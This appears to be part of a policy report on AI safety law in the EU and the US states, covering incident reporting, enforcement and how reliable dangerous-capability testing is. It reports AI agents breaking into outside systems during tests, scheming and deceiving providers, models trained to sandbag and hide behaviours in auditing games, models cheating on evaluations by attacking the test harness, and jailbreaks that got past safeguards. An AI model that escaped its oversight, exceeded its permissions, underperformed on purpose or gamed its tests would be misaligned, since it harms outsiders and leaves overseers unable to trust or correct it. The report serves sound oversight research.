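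Anyone can therefore compare two companies' frameworks, or one company's framework before and after a change, but outsiders generally cannot check a score. The state statutes require only a summary of the assessment results, not the transcripts, token limits or random samples that the AI Office receives. A transparency report could accurately give a low score from a weak test, and the company would not have to disclose in the summary that the test was weak.

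### Incident deadlines

Providers must also report when something goes wrong. The EU deadlines below come from Measure 9.3 of the Code and start when the provider learns that its model was involved.

| Law | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the weights | 5 days |
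| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

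A provider should take Illinois's deadlines from the Act itself and not assume that they match those of the other two states.

The definitions of a reportable incident differ more than the deadlines do. In California, loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its provider to get around controls can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company could argue that it had nothing to report in California. The Code, however, has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches.

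A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident gives an advantage to companies that don't look for incidents. Anthropic, for example, found a January break-in only when it searched its transcripts a second time, months later. The Code tries to counter this advantage by requiring providers to watch police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users how to report problems.

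An EU incident report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the provider's response. It also includes a root cause analysis, which covers the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguard that failed. Few companies could finish all of this in two days, so the first report can be brief. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

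act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that, in the Commission's view, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also points out that the relevant evidence is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a provider learns of an incident. A provider should therefore keep logs routinely, because it cannot recreate them for an investigator.

### The AI Office's powers

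Wilson Sonsini explains that the AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues". If these do not settle its concerns, it can formally demand information, then test the model, then require the provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

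Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web that a company can be fined for refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation, even if it has broken no safety rule. Companies based in the United States can be fined too.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the office would test models. It has applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, and this access can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. It can set minimum speeds so that a provider cannot obstruct a test with a slow connection. It can also make the provider switch off logging of the Commission's access. Otherwise, a company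 could see the test questions and train its next model on them.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider any contract they have had with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify them, but a strict reading of independence would exclude many candidates, since the people best qualified to test frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. The Commission can also appoint members of its scientific advisory panel directly.

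In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It must see a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. This resembles what the US government did to Anthropic in June, but the Commission must also have a prima facie finding that the provider broke the Act.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider receives the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file unredacted if they agree not to share it with their client. The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from the day it ended.

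### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were less simple than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models.

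*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Most of this first round concerned copyright. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies about copyright, and to some providers of the most advanced models about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission did not send the safety questions to every such provider because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

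The safety questions covered three subjects:

- **Security:** how providers protect their models, physically and digitally, against theft by people or by AI
- **External evaluation:** how much access outside evaluators get, and what the company does with safety recommendations from outside
- **Monitoring:** how the company watches the use of a model after release

These match the parts of the Code that leave most to the provider's judgement. The AI Office can compare answers from several companies to learn what the best of them do, and then ask the others why they do less.

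If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one, and the company then risks a fine for not answering. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to decide in advance who is responsible for the response, who does the legal review and who checks its accuracy. Technical staff should check accuracy, because an answer about token limits or filter performance can be wrong in ways a lawyer would not notice.

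### Questions about the escaped agents

Officials confirmed to Foo (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about that summer's break-ins before making them public. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of a recall. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly link its strongest measure to particular incidents.

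The Commission had demanded information from both companies by 9 October, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that it did so after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. On the same day, Virkkunen met the scientific panel to discuss loss of control and how well people can still monitor models. The panel's experts warned that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

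The Commission sent further questions in November, asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, information the Code already expects in a Model Report.

#### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

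The incidents took place during testing, before the companies had placed the models on the EU market. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026) that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He called it a stretch to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service.

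An unnamed Commission official accepted that the Commission would not enforce the Act during the testing phase, but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison explains why people might want the law to apply, but it does not show that the law applies. The exemption depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market, and a break-in does not amount to that. Article 2 does withhold the exemption from "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

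Other parts of the law help the Commission more. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. The Commission's guidance treats some internal use as placing a model on the market if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Both companies also signed a Code that commits them to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". The Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act, but a signatory that relies on the Code to prove compliance would find it awkward to argue that its tests fall outside the Code.

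Virkkunen maintains that the existing rules are adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). The requests do not seriously test that claim, because much of the information requested, such as how a company monitors released models, concerns products already on sale. The dispute will matter if the Commission tries to fine a company for the escape itself. By late November, the Commission had announced no finding against either company.

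### Enforcement in the United States

Only the attorney general can bring a case under California's SB 53. The clearest example so far of a possible breach comes from a private watchdog group, The Midas Project, which in February 2026 accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company had treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability. According to the group, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for such a model, and the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had complied.

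The argument was about the meaning of one sentence in the company's own framework. Under SB 53, a court would have to interpret such a sentence before deciding whether the company had broken the law, and the company can rewrite the sentence afterwards if it publishes a justification.

Outsiders may also learn little about what California is investigating. The state keeps incident reports and summaries of internal risks out of its public records. Its Office of Emergency Services will start publishing information about incidents in 2027, but only in anonymised, combined form. The duties in New York and Illinois have not yet begun, so those states cannot enforce them.

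Others have used older laws. A legal non-profit sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Bot Mutiny notes that in October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, reportedly demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither action depends on what a company promised in its safety framework.

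### Whether companies do what they promise

Researchers can grade a company's documents without its cooperation, so most studies of compliance measure what companies write or disclose.

The review by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, discussed earlier, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and governs the whole process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could make much of the improvement by adopting practices already in use elsewhere.

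Those scores show how far voluntary practice falls short of what the reviewers would expect in aviation or nuclear power. They do not measure legal compliance, since even a framework that scored 8% might satisfy SB 53.

Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, examined whether companies already claimed to do what the Code would require. They compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with companies' public documents and, for most measures, found relevant passages from at least five companies. The study assigns no grades, and a passage in a policy does not prove that staff follow it. But the findings weaken the complaint that the Code requires practices that no company follows.

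Companies have had longer to act on the voluntary commitments of 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the public conduct of 16 companies against a rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security, since the study could credit only what companies disclosed.

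There is less evidence about binding duties, and it is not encouraging. Euractiv found that many providers had published only cursory versions of the training-data summary that the AI Act requires, or none at all. Publishing the summary is among the simplest duties in the Act, and a regulator can detect a missing one by looking at a website, whereas a missing biology test is much harder to detect.

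Published test reports can also mislead, even when they arrive on time. METR found, through access to internal data, that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Someone grading the published report against a checklist could not have found the error.

### Vague promises and false statements

Critics argue that disclosure laws favor companies that make vague promises. Suppose one company promises "appropriate testing for biological risks", and another promises not to release a model that more than doubles novices' success in planning an attack. Both then run the same careless test and release a model that triples it. The second company has broken a promise that a court can enforce, while the first can reply that it considered its testing appropriate.

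Defenders reply that these laws make false statements punishable. California's SB 53 penalizes large providers for materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their own frameworks. Before the law, a company that exaggerated its testing risked mainly embarrassment. SB 53 also protects an employee who knows that the company skipped a test and reports it.

The reply is sound for statements of fact, such as a claim that staff ran a test or that a filter blocked 99% of attacks, but it does little about a promise that contains no fact. The law also excuses statements a company made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which will cover many optimistic judgements about risk. The accusation against OpenAI shows the imbalance. It was possible only because the company had written down what a "high" rating would trigger, and nobody could bring the same accusation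 over xAI's short, general framework.

Publishing puts pressure on companies that the law does not, since customers, journalists and researchers can see whose framework has the least substance. Yet the scores of 8% to 35% come from frameworks that companies had already published, so publication alone had not produced good ones.

The objection is weaker against the EU's approach, because the Code specifies what a Model Report must contain. A signatory that wrote only "appropriate testing" would be leaving out the scores, the elicitation methods and the samples, and the AI Office could demand them. If the company then gave incomplete or misleading answers, it could be fined for that alone.

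The EU has difficulty checking what providers report. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk reports, The Future Society and other groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and evaluation results. The AI Office has the legal power to verify these claims, including by running its own tests on a model's weights, but the work needs specialists. Only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety when Pisonero Hernández reported on it, before the enforcement powers took effect.

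## How often testing finds dangerous capabilities

Required testing protects people only if it usually finds a model's dangerous capabilities. A provider can report every test honestly and still have missed one. The best evidence on how often testing finds them comes from experiments in which researchers planted a flaw in a model and checked whether testers found it.

### What a reliable test would do

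A reliable test finds most of the dangers that are present (high sensitivity) and raises few false alarms about models without them. Two competent teams that use it on the same model also reach the same conclusion.

Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Studies that met this standard would still miss an effect of that size one time in 20.

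Evaluators can estimate the rate of false alarms by testing models they know are too weak to be dangerous. Sensitivity, the share of a model's dangerous capabilities that testing finds, is much harder to estimate because nobody has a full list of what a frontier model can do. Testers who find eight dangerous capabilities have found 80% of them if the model has ten, but 8% if it has a hundred.

One way to estimate how many flaws testing has missed is to compare two teams' findings. Suppose each team finds 20 flaws, and 16 are on both lists. The second team found 80% of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about 80% of all flaws, which puts the total at about 25. Together the teams have found 24, so only about one should be left. But this assumes the teams search independently. If some flaws are hard for everyone to find, both teams will miss them and the estimate will be too low.

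In *HoF-Bench* (2026), researchers asked ten AI models to find security flaws in ordinary software and had a full list of the flaws they were testing for. All ten models found 21 of the flaws, and none found another 11. Nine of those 11 were in programs written in C, a language in which the median model found only 31% of the flaws. Without the full list, someone comparing the models' results would have seen a lot of agreement and no sign of the 11 missed flaws.

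### Blind tests with planted flaws

#### Hidden abilities

The most relevant experiment for dangerous-capability testing is a game run by researchers from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic (Taylor, Black et al., 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team of three or four people prepared five models, training two of them to score below their real ability on some tests. The team did not train the other three to underperform, but gave two of these harmless quirks, such as switching languages in the middle of an answer, to mislead the testers. A second team of the same size then had to work out which models had been trained to underperform.

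| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 160 person-hours | 80 more person-hours |
| Access | Prompts, transcripts and the models' internal activity | The same, plus further training of the models |
| Underperforming models caught | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Honest models wrongly flagged | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Models judged correctly | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Tossing a coin for each of the five models would have given 2.5 correct answers on average. After the first phase, the testers were confident that only one of the models should be deployed, and it was one of the two hiding an ability. In the second phase they caught that model but stopped suspecting the other.

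Further training was the most useful method. After training on a single correct example of a task, both underperforming models regained their full scores on that task. The training sometimes raised honest models' scores too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. This hardly matters to a provider that only wants to know what its model can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term remedy. The testers ran out of time to try it on every model and task, but later analysis suggested that it would have exposed the second model.

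Taylor and colleagues warn that one team and ten models, including five from a practice round, are too few to give a detection rate. In the practice round, which used simpler models and allowed 40 person-hours, the testers also missed one of two underperforming models. The planted models may be harder to catch than a model that underperforms by accident, because their trainers wanted to fool the testers. They may also be easier to correct than a model that has its own reasons to hide an ability.

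#### Hidden behaviours

A larger experiment examined models' tendencies rather than their capabilities. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of an open model. The behaviours included constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

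An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made at most ten guesses each time. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations. With the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, this rose to 58.0%.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 extra tools than it did by chatting alone. A detection rate from one group of planted models is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another group. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group future frontier models will resemble.

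Tools that used access to a model's internal activity helped on some models but never did as well as the best prompting tools. One of them made models report faults they did not have, which led the agent to pursue false leads. Access is still worth having, but granting it does not ensure that evaluators will find more.

These rates are generous because the agent needed only one correct guess in ten, though its small model and limited number of tokens may have lowered them. The experiment cannot give a false-alarm rate because every model had a planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective in a model.

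#### Repeated runs and better designs

Testers who can find a flaw may still miss it on a given run. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 runs in which AI models attacked one system with known weaknesses. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs and Claude in 61%, though overloaded servers cut some of Claude's runs short. The study recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target.

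Repeating a test quickly reduces the chance of missing a flaw through bad luck. If each run has a 61% chance of success, three independent runs would all fail only about 6% of the time. But more runs by the same tester do not help if that tester has no way of finding the flaw.

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a blind test whose design evaluators of frontier models could copy. An AI auditor, GPT-6 Astra, examined medical prediction models by querying them. Each flawed model was paired with a matching model that lacked the flaw and answered in the same form, so the researchers could measure false alarms as well as misses. They also saved every query and checked whether the auditor had tried to look inside the test software instead of examining the model.

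### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose that 30% of comparable models have a certain dangerous capability. A test finds it in 80% of the models that have it and raises a false alarm for 5% of those that do not. Among 1,000 models, 300 have the capability, and the test misses 60 of them. It correctly clears 665 of the other 700. That makes 725 clean results, of which 60 are wrong:

60 ÷ 725 ≈ 8%

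If the test finds the capability in only half the models that have it, it misses 150 models, and the chance that a model that passes has the capability rises to about 18% (150 ÷ 815). The table gives this chance for other levels of sensitivity, with the other assumptions unchanged.

| Sensitivity | Chance that the capability is present after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 95% | 2% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 50% | 18% |
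| 22% | 26% |

The last row uses roughly the average detection rate for the hardest models in *AuditBench*. At that rate, a clean result lowers the chance only from 30% to 26%, so a provider would learn almost nothing from it.

False alarms also make a clean result less reassuring. If testers flag safe models as often as dangerous ones, their verdict does not help distinguish the two. In the sandbagging game, the testers flagged honest models more often than underperforming ones, so a model they cleared was, if anything, more likely to be underperforming than it had seemed before the test. Five models are too few to generalize from, but the result shows why a provider should report both how often its testers flag safe models and how often they miss dangerous ones.

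The starting assumption matters just as much. For weaknesses in safeguards, 30% is much too low, since UK AISI had broken every system it had tested by late 2025. If 95% of systems have such a weakness and the test is as good as in the first example, a system with a clean result still has an 80% chance of having the weakness. A provider that fails to find a jailbreak should usually keep looking.

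A second clean result from another team would lower the 8% to about 2% if the two teams' errors were independent, but very little if both teams tended to miss the same capabilities.

### When several teams test the same model

#### The same benchmark, different scores

In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran the same public benchmarks on an open model, Llama 3.1 405B. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the model first scored 89.9% on school mathematics problems in Singapore's test and 96.4% in the American one. After the institutes shared their code and logs, they traced the gap to differences in token limits and how their software read the model's answers. The score in Singapore's test then rose to 96.2%.

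Scores on a reading test ranged from 73.3 to 82.7. The American team, which had spent more time refining its prompts, got the highest score. Neither test measured a dangerous capability, but similar differences could change which risk tier a model is placed in.

By 2025 the institutes' network was testing AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 79 hacking tasks that two models attempted repeatedly. One model solved 39 of the tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so on 45. An evaluator who ran each task only once could therefore have reported either success or failure on about half of them. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and changed little after that.

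The form of the test also mattered. In another part of the exercise, the institutes tested whether agents would take part in fraud or leak private information. UK AISI reports that the best rate of safe behaviour in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise based on conversations. The two exercises used different models and questions, so their results are only roughly comparable. AI judges often disagreed with the people who scored the same transcripts, and the institutes concluded that such judges could not yet replace people.

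The EU's AI Office was one of three network members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), so the EU's regulator has seen first-hand how much these results vary. In July 2026, according to UK AISI, the network was still discussing how to make evaluations comparable, including the settings used to run a model and the criteria for scoring it.

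#### Instructions and background material

Red-teaming leaves more room for disagreement than a benchmark does, partly because of how organisers word the task. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and finds that some organisers gave testers a single line of instructions, while others gave them several hundred words of rules, examples and definitions.

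The researchers then ran 22,500 simulated attacks on five open models. They kept the attacking model and its method the same and varied only the instructions, using 45 versions based on five real exercises. Attacks succeeded more often with very broad or very specific instructions than with moderately specific ones. They also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when the instructions explicitly defined harm. People might respond differently to the same instructions than the attacking model did.

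Feffer and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret red-team results without knowing the instructions given to the testers. A provider should therefore include those instructions in its report to the regulator, so that an auditor can see which harms the testers had a reason to look for.

Results from automated auditing tools also depend on what information the auditor is given. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri, a tool in which an auditor model invents a scenario, a target model responds and other models judge the response, to measure how far models would cheat on impossible programming tasks. Scores ranged from 1 to 10. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditor could read records of the target's behaviour on a related benchmark. In another pairing, it fell from 4.8 to 1.3 when the auditor received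 a real software project as inspiration.

A summary of the benchmark, without any records, produced most of the increase. The judges agreed only moderately with one another. A provider using Petri could therefore get a reassuring or an alarming report on the same model, depending on a seemingly harmless choice of background material.

#### Tests of dangerous abilities

Evaluators have compared frontier models most often on hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes red-teaming for advanced hacking and biology before the model's release on 23 April. UK AISI also tested GPT-5.5 and found it comparable to Claude Mythos Preview at hacking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that the institute's jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute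 from checking the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reports that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. On average, it reached step 17 of 32, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

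Two careful teams could easily disagree about whether Kimi K3 can complete the attack, because it succeeded only once. If its true success rate is 10%, a team that made five attempts would have a 59% chance of seeing no success. That team could honestly report that the model was unable to complete the attack, while a team that made more attempts could report that it succeeded.

Rival companies have tested each other's models too. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* reports that in 2025 OpenAI found its own o3 and o4-mini resisted jailbreaks better than Anthropic's Claude models. OpenAI may well be right, but someone without a stake in the result should repeat the test before anyone relies on the ranking.

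### Dangers found and missed in practice

The cases below come from system cards, incident reports and other accounts of recent tests. "Afterwards" means after release or after the model had done something harmful.

| Outcome | Date | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Found before release | 2025 | Apollo Research found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 schemed and deceived. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem by release. |
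| Found before release | April 2026 | Anthropic found a large increase in the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview and restricted access to it. |
| Found before release | 2026 | Amazon's researchers found that an unreleased model materially helped people plan radiological attacks. Amazon retrained it and updated its filters. |
| Found only afterwards | July 2026 | A security alert led OpenAI to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. |
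| Found only afterwards | July 2026 | UK AISI discovered that Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a test. |
| Found only afterwards | July 2026 | Anthropic searched old transcripts and found that its models had broken into real companies' systems. |
| Found only afterwards | November 2026 | METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. |
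| Disputed or unsettled | April 2026 | UK AISI could not confirm that OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5 stopped the jailbreak it had found. |
| Disputed or unsettled | May 2026 | Commentators questioned whether Mythos Preview's hacking ability was as unusual as the restricted release suggested. |
| Disputed or unsettled | June 2026 | The US government treated a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 as a serious threat. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same work. |

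Mythos Preview's hacking skill is well documented, but how rare that skill was is disputed. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 was already generally available when UK AISI rated the two as comparable. It also cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did just as well with more help from the user. If these comparisons are right, testers found a real danger but may have overestimated how much restricting one model would reduce it.

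The table omits Kimi K3 because the joint evaluation does not show what Moonshot AI knew beforehand. The government testers published their results on 23 July, a few days before the planned release of the model's weights. This was early enough to inform a decision about the weights, but users had already had access to the hosted model for a week.

In the cases found before release, testers were looking for a danger they had already identified. The break-ins happened while testers were measuring how well the models could hack, and the testers had not asked whether the models would attack real outsiders. UK AISI says it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. It also notes that there was no clear evidence of similar behaviour outside tests.

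Once evaluators know about a danger, they can test later models for it. In July, Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned attack on the software supply chain, which revealed a previously unknown danger. By 28 September, UK AISI had a new evaluation for this type of attack. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Some apparent discoveries of dangerous capabilities may be false alarms because models can cheat on the tests. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, models searched online for solutions or attacked the system that ran the test. UK AISI warns that its monitor may miss some attempts, so a few of the successes it counts as genuine could still result from cheating.

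#### Publicity and silence

The share of cases in the table where testing found a dangerous capability is not a detection rate, because companies and governments decide which cases become public. A company may gladly announce that its new model is too powerful for general release, since the announcement also advertises the model. It has much less reason to announce that it overlooked a dangerous capability.

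The timing of public disclosure also varies. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported UK AISI's incident within nine days of its detection. Google's incident became public only in September, so a list of such incidents drawn up in August would have omitted it.

Some test results are never published. When the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies about outside testing, xAI replied that it had commissioned some but did not name the evaluators, so readers cannot ask them what they found.

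The table can make testing look worse than it is because it leaves out dangers that providers found early and removed without reporting them. It also leaves out dangers in released models that nobody has noticed yet, which has the opposite effect. These unnoticed dangers are probably a bigger problem for biology than for hacking, because a break-in leaves traces on someone's computer, while a person who learns something dangerous from a model may leave none that anyone checks.

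### Whether a legal duty makes a difference

A legal duty to test can uncover more dangers only if it leads providers to test more, or better, than they otherwise would. CSIS found that the US state laws stay close to existing industry practice, so they may change little except paperwork for a company that already tested its models thoroughly. Any larger effect should appear at companies that tested little before.

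#### Comparing before and after

Researchers cannot yet use the American laws to compare testing before and after a mandate, because the duties in New York and Illinois have not taken effect and California's law does not itself require adversarial testing.

The EU has required adversarial testing since August 2025, but comparing results from before and after would be hard to interpret. Models became much better at hacking over that period, so testers would probably have found more dangers in 2026 even with the same methods. Companies also tightened their tests after the summer's break-ins, for reasons that had little to do with Article 55. Nearly all the largest providers sell in the EU, so there are few similar companies outside the law to compare them with.

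All the dangers in the table of cases that testers missed came to light after the EU duty began, at companies that had signed the Code, so the duty did not guarantee that testers would find them. The table cannot show how many more they would have missed without the duty. Some of the successes also did not result from a legal mandate, since no law required Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

The AI Office could use the reports that providers already send it to track how many days each provider spends on testing, how many attempts it makes at each task and how often outsiders take part. By comparing these figures from year to year, the office could see whether the law had changed the amount of effort. To learn whether that effort found more dangers, it would need each provider's testers and their outside evaluators to take blind tests every year on the same set of models with planted flaws.

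#### Evidence from other sectors

Banking has the closest legal parallel. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, financial firms selected by their supervisors must undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. Testers study the criminals or governments most likely to attack a bank, then imitate their methods against its live systems. The rules are more specific than Article 55 because they set a minimum testing frequency and qualifications for testers. The supervisor also confirms that the test met the requirements.

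That confirmation is evidence that the bank did the test, but it does not show that fewer attacks succeeded afterwards. Simply comparing tested and untested banks would be misleading, because supervisors select the firms whose failure would do the most damage, and attackers have reason to target the same firms. A fairer study would compare banks just above and just below the selection threshold, or track banks over time as they became subject to the duty at different dates.

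Even a good result for banks would only partly apply to AI. A tester who sets out to reach a bank's payment system knows when the attack has succeeded, and the bank can usually repair the weakness, but often neither is true of a frontier model.

The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat provides stronger evidence about compulsory checks, although the auditors measured emissions and did no red-teaming. The law required audits of every factory in the study, so changes in how the audits worked, not the requirement itself, led to more accurate reports and lower pollution. Under the Illinois audit, an AI company hires its own auditor, which is closer to the old arrangement that produced the false reports.
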